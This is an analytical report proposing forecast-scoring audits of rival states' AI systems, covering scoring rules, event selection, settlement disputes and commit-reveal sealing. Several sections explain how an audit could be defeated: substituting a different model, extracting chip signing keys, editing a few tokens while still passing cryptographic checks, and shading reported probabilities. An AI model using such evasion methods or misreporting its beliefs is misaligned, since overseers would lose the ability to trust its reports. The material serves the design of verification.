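# Auditing a rival AI's beliefs by scoring its forecasts on jointly agreed events

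## Why a rival's beliefs need checking, and what a forecast score measures

A forecast audit is a way for one party, the auditor, to check what a rival's AI system, the audited system, expects to happen when the auditor cannot look inside it. Two parties that distrust each other, most obviously two states, agree on a set of future events that both will be able to observe. Each party's AI system states a probability for every event, and a formula later scores the probabilities against what happened. In a mutual audit, each side is both auditor and audited. Nobody appears to have run such an audit between rivals, or even published a design for one. The evidence on how it would work comes from weather forecasting, statistics, economics and recent experiments on language models.

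If a government relies on an AI system for advice about arms or treaties, its neighbours will want to know how the system will act. They cannot easily learn this by inspecting it. Current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and even their developers can interpret only part of what those numbers encode. A rival usually cannot see the numbers at all, and would have reason to distrust any copy it received.

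### Why a verified objective is not enough

A system's behaviour depends on at least three things: its objective, its beliefs and its planner. The objective ranks outcomes. The beliefs are the probabilities the system gives to those outcomes. They come from its world model, which is whatever in the system determines what it expects to happen, including what it expects to follow from its own actions. The planner turns the objective and beliefs into action. The term "planner" comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), where it means a function that takes in a reward and gives out a policy, a rule for acting. That paper puts all of a person's biases into the planner, but for an audit it makes more sense to treat beliefs separately, since they are the part that events can contradict.

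Suppose a system must decide whether to arm. Arming brings a loss of 20. Staying unarmed brings no loss if the other side keeps its word and a loss of 100 if it cheats. If the probability of cheating is *p*, the expected loss from staying unarmed is 100*p*, so the system arms when *p* is above 0.2. Two systems with this same objective and planner can still act differently. One puts the chance of cheating at 0.1, expects to lose 10 by staying unarmed, and stays unarmed. The other puts it at 0.3, expects to lose 30, and arms. An inspector who had confirmed that both systems minimise the same losses would still not know which of them was about to arm.

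Even very capable AI systems may not end up with the same beliefs. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that AI systems built by different parties will not arrive at the same priors (the probabilities they start from) by default, and that conflicting priors about each other's private information can leave everyone worse off. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* lists this among the problems that more intelligence does not remove.

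Without forecasts, an auditor often can't work out a rival's beliefs from its conduct, because conduct depends on both beliefs and objectives. In the arming example, a system that believes 0.1 but counts being caught unarmed as a loss of 300 also arms, so an observer can't distinguish it from the system that believes 0.3. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* describes a case where this ambiguity causes serious harm. In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a split of a pot of money and a Responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Clifton's Responder regards any offer below 0.4 of the pot as unfair, and accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds *F* + *I*. Here *F* is how much the Responder dislikes unfair treatment, which is part of its objective, and *I* is how much it expects to gain in later games from a reputation for refusing, which is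 a belief. An observer can learn only the sum from past play, because a Responder with *F* = 0.15 and *I* = 0.05 makes the same choices in every observable game as one with *F* = 0.05 and *I* = 0.15.

The players then play a game that both know is the last. Reputation no longer matters, so the *F* = 0.15 Responder accepts any offer above 0.15 and the other accepts any offer above 0.05. A Proposer who is 90% sure of the reputation explanation maximizes its expected share by offering slightly more than 0.05. By its own estimate, it can expect 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the pot, compared with 0.85 if it offers slightly more than 0.15, which either Responder would accept. If the Responder is in fact the one that hates unfairness, it refuses and neither player gets anything. The Proposer could not have predicted this refusal from past games, however many they had played.

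Asking a system for forecasts is an attempt to measure its beliefs directly, separately from its objective. This works only if the system acts on the probabilities it states, which needs its own test.

### Questions with outcomes and questions without

A question is scorable if both sides will observe the outcome and have agreed on how to decide the answer officially. Examples are "Will the rival launch a long-range missile test before 1 July?" and "Will commercial satellite images show a second runway at this base by the end of the year?"

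An unscorable question has no outcome that both sides will see in time. Nobody will learn what the rival would do after an attack that never comes, or whether it would have kept a treaty if inspections had stopped. Other questions are unscorable because the answer arrives in twenty years or because only one side can see it. The arming decision depended on the chance of cheating, and a side that cheats well in secret leaves the other with nothing to score. So the audit may well be unable to directly test the probability that matters most for behaviour. A system could forecast missile tests and runways very accurately and still be badly wrong about retaliation. Selective bias here means error, deliberate or not, that appears on unscorable questions but not on scorable ones. Whether the audit is worth running depends on how tightly a good record on scorable questions limits selective bias.

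### Scores that reward honesty

A rival's stated probabilities are of little use if it can improve its score by misreporting what it believes. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A system that believes the probability is 0.3 would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.3 but only 0.30 for saying 0, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

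A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the distribution it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. An audit needs the strict kind, and "proper" means that from here on. Gneiting and Raftery count higher scores as better; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats scores as penalties, so that lower is better. Write *r* for the reported probability and *x* for the outcome, 1 or 0. The two standard rules, both as penalties, are:

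Brier score: (*r* − *x*)²

Logarithmic score: −ln *r* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *r*) if it does not

The Brier score dates from 1950. Gneiting, in a 2004 talk, credited the logarithmic one to work by Good in 1952. That the Brier score rewards honesty takes two lines to prove. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *r*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*

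= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the report, and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* = *p*. A system that believes the probability is 0.3 and reports 0.3 expects a score of 0.21. If it reports 0.1, it expects 0.25.

This lie worsens the forecaster's score by just 0.04. The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. A state that benefits elsewhere when the auditor believes a false forecast has an outside stake, and a penalty of 0.04 may not deter it.

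Neither the Brier rule nor the logarithmic rule is right for every audit. They differ most on rare events, which many strategic questions are about. If one system gives a surprise attack a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.001, and the attack happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A system that gave the attack a probability of zero would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty, so under the logarithmic rule one careless zero can outweigh the rest of a system's record.

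Propriety also concerns only the link between belief and report, so a system can report its beliefs honestly and still score very badly because those beliefs are wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score runs together two abilities that an auditor should look at separately. Calibration is the property that events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the standard way to pull them apart, which Murphy published in 1973. Group the *N* forecasts by the probability stated. In group *k* there are *n*ₖ forecasts, all stating *P*ₖ, and a fraction *f*ₖ of the events happen. Across all *N* events the fraction that happen, the base rate, is *b*. Then

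Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- calibration error = the sum over groups of (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *P*ₖ)²
- discrimination = the sum over groups of (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)²
- uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*), which depends on the events and not on the forecaster

(Statisticians say "reliability" for the calibration term and "resolution" for discrimination.)

A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. The other side could breach an agreement at any of 100 sites, and does so at 30. Three systems forecast the probability of a breach at each site, and each system faces the earlier arming decision there, with the same losses. System A assigns 0.3 to every site. System B assigns 0.9 to 20 sites, where 18 breaches occur, and 0.15 to the other 80, where 12 occur. System C assigns 0.7 to the same 20 sites and 0.25 to the rest.

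| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Sites where it arms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 100 | 2,000 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.120 | 20 | 1,600 |
| C | 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.136 | 100 | 2,000 |

A is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about any particular site. Anyone who can look up the base rate can match it, which is one reason an auditor who tests only calibration is easy to fool.

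C is the more worrying case. Its score is close to B's, and it sorts the sites exactly as well. But it forecasts 0.25 where 0.15 would be right, and because the threshold for arming is 0.2, it arms at 80 sites where B does not. A small error can change the decision if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold, yet it barely affects an average over 100 questions.

Zhu and Ebert point out that a user can always correct calibration statistically after the fact, but cannot improve discrimination this way. A weather service using C's forecasts can therefore read 0.25 as 0.15. The same correction improves an auditor's own estimates for the sites, but the rival's system still arms on 0.25, so the auditor needs the uncorrected number to predict what the rival will do.

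The base rate is also easy to beat. Siegert compared forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983–2009 with two simple reference forecasts, using a relative of the Brier score suited to quantities. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees (lower is better). The long-run spread of temperatures scored 0.22, and a rule based on the previous year's temperature scored 0.18. Switching from the weaker reference to the stronger cut the discrimination credited to the forecasts from about 0.079 to 0.043. An audit therefore needs a strong reference forecaster, meaning a person, crowd, market or AI whose forecasts on the same events serve as the comparison. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the price on the prediction market Polymarket, so an AI system that only copies the public odds scores zero.

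### What others have proposed

Existing plans for checking a rival's AI mostly concern hardware and training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty between the United States and China that would monitor large training runs, ban the largest and restrict some research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements even under pessimistic assumptions, and that rules on data centres are among the most promising. War on the Rocks also treats computing power as the simplest thing to watch. It recalls that nuclear tests were hard to verify because seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that the resulting treaty left underground tests out.

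*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The layers are meant to establish which models, data and code a state used, so that others can run any tests they choose on them. A forecast audit could be one of those tests. It would need this kind of verification, because otherwise a rival could submit one model for the audit and put another in charge of its forces. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technical layers do not exist yet.

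Testing a rival AI's behaviour comes closer to checking its beliefs. A proposal published in Lawfare would have rivals exchange results from evaluations of their military AI, modelled on Cold War data exchanges. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries agree on rules of conduct for their models, such as never executing a military first strike. They estimate, with a question mark, that this would take between one and 100 years, and warn that current evaluations cannot measure what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Even a model that always followed the rule as it understood it could strike first if it wrongly believed the enemy had already launched, because it would not regard its own strike as the first.

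The closest theoretical result is by Critch and Russell (2017). *Servant of Many Masters* considers two parties who share one AI system instead of auditing each other's. In its example, a robot must divide a cake of unknown colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, Bob is 90% sure that it is green, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer what is in effect a bet. The paper proves that if a policy cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other, it must multiply the weight on each party's interests by the probability that party's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the weights to nine to one in Alice's favour. The logarithm of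 each party's multiplier is a running logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so the shared system in effect scores its owners' forecasts.

But the theorem assumes that each party already knows what the other believes, and Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Rivals with opaque systems lack that knowledge, so an audit would have to supply it.

Foresight Arena, which runs live on a public blockchain, already does much of the bookkeeping that an audit between rivals would need. AI systems commit to sealed forecasts before a deadline and reveal them afterwards. A program then scores the forecasts against outcomes from an independent record, so nobody has to trust a referee. Foresight Arena compares forecasters but does not address what a good score implies about a forecaster's beliefs on questions that never settle.

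1. The two sides agree on a list of events and on how to settle each one.
2. Each system states its probabilities, and each side seals them before anyone knows the outcomes.
3. The sides settle the events and score the forecasts against a reference forecaster, with a test and a number of events that they fixed beforehand.
4. The auditor uses related scorable questions to probe the answers that nobody can score.
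5. The auditor checks whether the system acts on the probabilities it states.
6. The auditor decides how much the result should change its trust in the rival's system.

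## Agreeing on the events and on how outcomes are settled

The choice of events can affect a score more than the quality of the forecasts does. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran Foresight Arena for 50 rounds in early 2026 with five language models, and the best and worst models had Brier scores only 0.013 apart (lower is better). Polymarket's own prices had a Brier score of 0.167 on sports questions and 0.234 on geopolitical ones, a gap of 0.067. A side that filled the list with sports questions could get a better score without forecasting any better, so neither side should write the list alone.

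### Building the pool

In one workable arrangement, each side proposes events and can veto any it cannot accept, and the final set is drawn at random from the remaining events. The draw matters because a side that knew the questions months ahead could prepare its system for exactly those, for instance by having analysts research them and adding the results to its training.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of AI forecasting that works much like this, but without the vetoes. Its question bank held 6,435 questions, half of them from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. Every two weeks it releases a set of 1,000 questions, sampled equally from each source, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts, which is too little time for people to answer them all by hand. Equal sampling would matter even more between rivals, because otherwise one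 side could fill the pool with thousands of variants of a single question that its system forecasts well.

Neither side will trust the other to draw the questions, but they can draw them together. Each side picks a secret number and seals it, using the method described below for forecasts. Once both numbers are sealed, the sides open them and feed the sum into an agreed procedure for picking questions. Neither side can steer the sum, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's. The side that opens second could still work out the result and refuse to open if it dislikes it, so the agreement has to treat a refusal as a failed audit.

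### Which events qualify

An event should enter the pool only if both sides can observe its outcome, neither can easily bring that outcome about, neither knows it when forecasts are submitted, and it will be known before the audit ends.

The condition about causing events rules out some questions that otherwise seem ideal. Both sides could settle the earlier question about a missile test by watching, but the rival decides whether to launch. Its system can forecast 1, and the rival can then launch the missile, which gives the system a perfect Brier score of 0. Ten such questions would show only that the system knows the government's plans. The same problem arises when the rival can prevent an event. If its government can refuse to sign a treaty without harming its own interests, it can make a forecast of 0 come true.

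A government's statisticians may also know next week's unemployment figure before it is published. Karger and colleagues use only questions with no known answer at the time of forecasting. Rival governments would have to use only questions whose answers neither of them knows, and neither can fully check what the other knows.

The deadline has to leave time for settlement. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) notes that Polymarket settles a question some time after the event, with a delay that depends on the procedure. The paper therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the question's rule. The rule should also state whether the event or the news of it must come before the deadline. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin. Strategy sold before the deadline but disclosed the sale after it.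 Polymarket ruled No, and traders sued.

### Settling what happened

Every Polymarket question has a named source, an end date and rules for edge cases. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) stresses that these rules, not the question's title, determine the outcome. An audit needs the same, plus an arbiter, a procedure for disputes and a date on which the answer becomes final. ForecastBench updates its answers as databases revise their figures, which suits a running leaderboard, but rivals will want one number that neither can reopen. For example, the rule for a question about protests might use ACLED's count as published on 15 May and ignore later revisions.

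Polymarket hands its disputes to a service called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the outcome stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives that period as two hours to two days. A fully escalated dispute goes to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, which takes another two to four days.

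Challenges are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 against 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. Most also seem innocent, since 54% of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined ended in a ruling that the proposal had come too early. Questions about armed forces would probably lead to more disputes than typical Polymarket questions because their wording leaves more room for argument.

A case from March 2025 should worry a negotiator. A Polymarket market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had not agreed to one, but Liu and colleagues recount that somebody proposed settling the market as Yes, somebody else challenged the proposal, and the vote upheld Yes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes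 the result to one large token holder who cast enough votes to sway it. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

Everyone in this case had the facts, but people with a possible interest in the answer could vote on it, and no one could overrule the vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and warns that token votes can fail when an attacker gains more from a wrong outcome than the attack costs. Both sides in an audit have an outside stake in how any disputed question is settled, so neither should hold a deciding vote.

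A few wrong settlements can distort a result. If a system gives 0.05 to an event that does not happen, its score is 0.0025. If the arbiter wrongly rules that the event happened, the score becomes 0.9025. Over 100 questions, this one error adds 0.009 to the average, and two such errors would add more than the 0.016 gap between systems B and C in the earlier example.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a second tier to the vote. A party that thinks the vote was wrong puts down a deposit and appeals to a trusted reviewer, and voters who backed a false outcome lose money. Two states have no reviewer with authority over both, and a fine would do little to deter either. They could instead use a panel of three, one from each side and a third whom both accept, and discard any event on which the panel can't agree.

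Discarding events lets a side improve its score by contesting the questions it forecast badly. Suppose a system averages 0.16 over 100 questions, and its government gets five thrown out that the system scored 0.8 on each. The average over the other 95 is 0.126. So the agreement should limit how many events a side may contest, and the panel should rule before it sees anyone's forecasts.

Some disputes come from the wording, and no arbiter can fix those. A market on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit attracted $242 million in trades. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, its outcome flipped from Yes to No after nine days of argument about what he had worn. Events can also turn out in ways the rules don't cover. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship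 that allowed only one winner, but Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title.

Polymarket can pay half to each side when a question has no clear answer. An audit should drop such a question, because scoring it against an outcome of ½ would give a perfect 0 to any system that forecast 0.5. Late clarifications are also a problem. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from the question writers, most of them issued after the question had opened and before anyone had proposed an answer. In an audit, a clarification issued after forecasts are submitted changes the question that the systems answered, so both sides should have to agree to it.

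### Sealing the forecasts

If one side publishes its forecasts first, the other can copy them, but if both wait until the events are over, either can change its forecasts to match the outcomes. Commit and reveal solves this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, but there is no known practical way to recover the data from the string or to find other data that give the same string. Foresight Arena uses it as follows.

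1. A program called RoundManager lists about seven Polymarket questions and the deadlines for the round.
2. Each AI system writes its forecasts as whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, so that 2,500 means 25%. It adds the number of the round and a salt, which is a secret random string of 32 bytes, and computes the hash of all three together.
3. Before the deadline the system sends only the hash to a second program, PredictionArena, which stores it. At the deadline RoundManager records Polymarket's prices for the later comparison.
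4. The system then reveals its forecasts and its salt. PredictionArena computes the hash again and accepts the forecasts only if it matches the stored one.
5. When the time for revealing is over, anyone can trigger the command that fetches the outcomes. PredictionArena scores the forecasts and skips questions that have not settled.

The salt prevents a rival from finding the forecasts by guessing. Seven forecasts in whole percentages allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. Without a salt, a rival computing a billion hashes a second could test all of them in about 30 hours and learn the forecasts before the deadline. A random 32-byte salt makes this search infeasible.

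Foresight Arena's users still have to trust other people for the questions and the answers. A curator picks the questions by trading volume and recent activity, and enters the reference prices. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made the curator a program that anyone can inspect, but concede that a different choice of markets would rank the systems differently. The outcomes come from the Gnosis Conditional Token Framework, a ledger of what each Polymarket question paid out. If the mineral-deal question had been in a round, the false Yes would have gone straight into the scores. Nechepurenko also found that Polymarket's code lets administrators pause a question, reset it or, after a waiting period, settle it by hand, though the code doesn't show how often they do so.

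In Foresight Arena, the systems reveal their forecasts before the outcomes are known. Rival governments might want to wait until every event has settled, so that neither can read the other's expectations while they are still useful and the panel doesn't know whom its rulings favour. But a side that knows it has done badly may then refuse to reveal its forecasts. ForecastBench replaces a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 0.5 on the rest, which is reasonable for a benchmark, where a gap is usually a technical fault. In an audit that used the crowd as its reference forecaster, however, a side could erase its worst misses by withholding those forecasts. A forecast that stays sealed should therefore get the worst possible score, a Brier score of 1.

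### Whether the tested system is the one in service

A matching hash proves that somebody fixed the forecasts before the deadline, but not that they came from the AI in service rather than another model or a group of analysts. Substitution already happens in commerce. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the developer's published weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The likely motive there was only to save money.

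Each side therefore has to freeze a version of its system and commit to it. It can hash the weights as it does its forecasts, but the weights alone do not determine what a system forecasts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a similar problem for public agencies. In its design, a secure processor measures the software, the weights, the instructions given to the model and the security settings, and signs the result. An outside verifier compares the signed result with a list that the agency published beforehand. For a forecast audit, the list would also have to name the system's tools and the information it may read.

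Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing such signed hashes between the test and everyday use, and in 2024 they estimated that the technique was one to four years away. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. The rival owns the machines and can open them. When researchers read protected data by attaching a device to a computer's memory, Intel (2025) repeated that its protection does not cover such physical attacks. A state that extracted the signing key from its own chips could sign a report for a model that was not running.

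Another option is to run the model again and compare the outputs. Exact comparison fails because tiny rounding differences accumulate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it always chose the most likely next word. The paper's method uses the same random numbers in both runs, and over 98% of tokens (words or pieces of words) then agree. It can detect a compressed copy of a model within 300 tokens. But the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, which no state will hand to a rival, so the copy would have to be kept in a data centre that both sides guard.

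Cryptographic proofs remove the need to hand over the copy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a way to prove that a response came from committed weights, hidden instructions and a committed rule for choosing words, without revealing any of them. Proving one response from a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The bigger problem for an audit is that, at the default setting, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in a response and still pass. The method can still catch a provider who runs a cheaper model, but a forecast may be a page of reasoning that ends in "0.15", and changing that to "0.05" alters only one or two tokens. Song acknowledges that the method may miss small changes like this, and that it does not check whether what the model's tools report is true.

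If a system searches the news, its forecasts may be honest but based on doctored articles. The two sides could prevent this by having both systems read only the same sealed archive. But a military system in service presumably also reads secret intelligence, which no government will put in a shared archive. The audit would then test the same weights on different inputs from those the system uses in service. Freezing the version causes a similar problem, because an audit can take months and the owner may replace the system before it ends.

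Even if the match is perfect, the rival may have a second system. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying a state's declared uses of AI from showing that it has no undeclared ones. The second task requires accounting for the state's known data centres and searching for hidden ones. Their methods are for operations that run thousands of chips for months, but one copy of a model that advises a general staff could need far fewer chips.

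### What the vetoes remove

Suppose two states, Red and Blue, seal their forecasts on 1 March and close the audit on 30 June. They start with ten candidate events.

| Candidate event | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral country's central bank raises its interest rate in May | Yes | Public, and neither side controls it |
| ACLED counts at least 10% more protests in Niger in April than in March | Yes | Public, and neither side controls it |
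| The ruling party of a neutral country loses an election in April | Yes | Public, and costly for either side to change |
| Two other states exchange fire across their border by 31 May | Yes | Neutral observers on the border report it |
| Blue's January unemployment rate, due out on 5 March, is above 5% | No | Blue's officials already have the figure |
| Red tests a long-range missile by 31 May | No | Red decides |
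| Red signs a border treaty with a neighbour by 31 May | No | Red can refuse at no cost |
| A Red submarine breaks down on patrol by 31 May | No | Blue could confirm it only by revealing how it tracks submarines |
| Commercial satellite images show a second runway at a Red base by 31 December | No | Falls due after the audit, and Red does the building |
| Red fires back if Blue destroys one of its radars | No | Blue does not attack, so there is nothing to observe |

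The four remaining events are all about other countries. Each rejection is reasonable on its own, but together they remove everything that Red and Blue might do to each other, which is what the strategic questions are about. The closest remaining event is the exchange of fire, which at least concerns how armed states behave under threat. A random draw can't correct this selection effect, because it only samples the remaining events, and a longer list built the same way would have the same gap. A good score on such a pool is therefore weaker evidence about the missing questions than you would expect from its sample size.

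A veto can also reveal the secret it was meant to protect. If Blue vetoes the submarine question, Red may guess that Blue can track Red's submarines. Blue can hide its reason by vetoing harmless events as well, but each extra veto shrinks the pool further. A cap on vetoes would keep the pool larger, but it might force a side to accept an event that exposes a source.

The two sides could recover some of the lost questions by scoring only the system whose government does not control the event. Only Blue's system would forecast Red's missile tests, for example. Red would then learn what Blue's AI expects it to do, which it badly wants to know. Red could still move a launch by a week to spoil Blue's score, but this would also spoil its own audit of Blue's system. Blue has a better reason to refuse, because if its system gave a probability of 0.97 to a launch that no public information pointed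 to, Red would know that its plans had leaked.

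## Getting the system to report what it expects

Sealing stops a side from changing its forecasts later, but it does not make them honest. A proper scoring rule ensures honesty only if the forecaster cares solely about its own score. A government under audit also cares about what its rival will do after reading the forecasts, and perhaps about beating the rival's score.

### Outside stakes

Suppose Red would like Blue to expect fighting on a distant border, because Blue would then move ships there. Red's system believes that the probability of fighting is *p* and reports *r*. The outcome *Y* is 1 if fighting breaks out and 0 if it does not. Let λ be what a full point of Brier score costs Red, and *b* what Red gains if the report rises from 0 to 1. Red's payoff is

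−λ(*r* − *Y*)² + *br*

and its expected payoff is

−λ(*r* − *p*)² − λ*p*(1 − *p*) + *br*.

This is largest where its slope, −2λ(*r* − *p*) + *b*, equals zero. The best report is therefore

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2λ).

The added term, the shading, is 0.05 when λ = 100 and *b* = 10, so Red reports 0.22 when it believes 0.17. If Red wants the event to look unlikely, *b* is negative and the report is too low. Raising λ shrinks the shading but never removes it.

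Outside stakes often depend on a decision, which can make the lies larger. Suppose Blue moves its ships only if the forecast reaches 0.5, and the move is worth 10 points to Red. Raising the report to 0.5 lowers Red's expected score by 100(0.5 − *p*)², which is less than 10 for any belief *p* above about 0.18. Red's system would report a belief of 0.2 as 0.5 but report a belief of 0.15 honestly. Blue could keep its threshold secret, but Boutilier (2011) points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that this only weakens the incentive to lie, because the forecaster can still guess it.

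Boutilier's remedy is to cancel the forecaster's stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor asks for the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor pays a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, which leaves the forecaster only the score to maximize. Blue could likewise subtract *br* from Red's reward. If Blue thought *b* was 8 when it was 10, Red would still shade its report by 2/200, or 0.01.

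This works less well between rivals. Blue would have to know how much Red gains from Blue's mistakes, which Red has strong reason to hide. Red must also agree to take part, and Boutilier shows that the compensation needed to guarantee this is largest when the two parties' interests directly conflict. He suggests choosing an expert whose interests match one's own, but an auditor can't choose its rival. The sides can raise λ by making something they both value, such as access to each other's test data, depend on the score. They can also pick questions with a small *b*. Those will mostly be about neutral countries, so this remedy narrows the pool in the same direction as the vetoes did.

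Fear of a bad score can also distort a report. A forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which appeals to a side that would rather have a mediocre score than risk a terrible one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a scoring rule that is proper for a risk-neutral forecaster may not be proper for a risk-averse one, and that an auditor who knows the forecaster's attitude to risk can adjust the payments to fix this. An auditor who doesn't know the forecaster's attitude can turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, since anyone who wants the prize will want the highest chance of winning it.

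### Spot checks and late answers

The sides may not be able to settle every question. If Red expects them to score a question only with probability π, the expected penalty shrinks by that factor and the best report becomes

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2λπ),

up to the limits of 0 and 1. With λ = 100 and *b* = 10 as before:

| Chance of scoring (π) | Shading before the limit | Report if the belief is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
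| 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | unlimited | 1.00 |

As π approaches zero, scoring stops constraining what the system reports. A system that believes the probability is 0.01 and one that believes it is 0.9 both report 1, so the auditor learns nothing from either report. For a question that can't be scored, π is exactly zero.

Random spot checks can help when questions are expensive to settle. Suppose 100 questions each need a visit from neutral inspectors, and the two sides can pay for only ten visits. They draw ten questions at random after both have sealed their forecasts, so every question has a π of 0.1. Multiplying the penalty on the drawn questions by ten brings λπ back to 100 and the shading back down from 0.5 to 0.05. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question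 on each test in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. Students will prepare evenly only if the assistant might grade any question and weights each grade by the inverse of that question's chance of being picked.

The multiplier raises the worst penalty on a single question from 100 to 1,000, which gives a side that fears bad scores more reason to move its forecasts towards 0.5. At a π of 0.001 the worst penalty would be 100,000, and at some point it exceeds what a state would accept. No multiplier helps when π is zero, so spot checks can stretch a small inspection budget over many questions, but only questions that somebody could check.

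Late disclosure is a weaker remedy. Two governments might promise to open their archives in twenty years and score old forecasts then, but Red collects its outside stake immediately. If Red discounts the future at 5% a year, the delayed penalty is worth 38% of one today, and the shading rises from 0.05 to 0.13. If Red also sees only a one-in-four chance that the archives will open, the shading rises to 0.53. The officials who approved the lie will also probably have left office before anyone scores it.

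Timing can distort reports even without an outside stake. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that the Brier score stops being proper if the forecaster discounts later rewards and the payment date depends on the outcome. Suppose that a breach of a treaty would come to light this year, but nobody could confirm that the treaty had held for another twenty. If *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the weights that Red puts on a score in each case, its best report is

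*r* = *w*₁*p* / (*w*₁*p* + *w*₀(1 − *p*)).

With weights of 1 and 0.38, a system that believes 0.3 will report 0.53. The sides can prevent this by applying all the scores on one fixed date. The formula also covers questions that can be settled in only one direction. If inspectors sometimes catch a cheat but can never prove that a site is clean, *w*₀ is zero and the best report is always 1.

### Prizes for the best score

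If both scores become public, people will treat the audit as a contest, and the forecast most likely to win a contest is often not the honest one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, here called Ann and Ben, who give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, Ann gets the better score only when the event does not happen, which she expects 20% of the time. If she says 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time. Andrew Landgraf similarly won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest by modelling the other entries as well as the games, then searching for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

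Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding more events need not remove the incentive to misreport. In their example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the others know nothing and say 0.5. Under the Brier score, the informed forecaster wins with honest reports if the less likely outcome occurs in fewer than 30% of events. If it reports 0.3 and 0.7 instead, that threshold rises to 40%, so it hedges however many events there are.

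The favourite gains very little by misreporting, though. With 32 events, an honest favourite would lose only about once in 1,200 contests, so caring even modestly about its score, and not only about winning, would keep it honest. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be nearly honest if they are evenly matched and unsure enough of each other's reports. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, which sealed forecasts already do.

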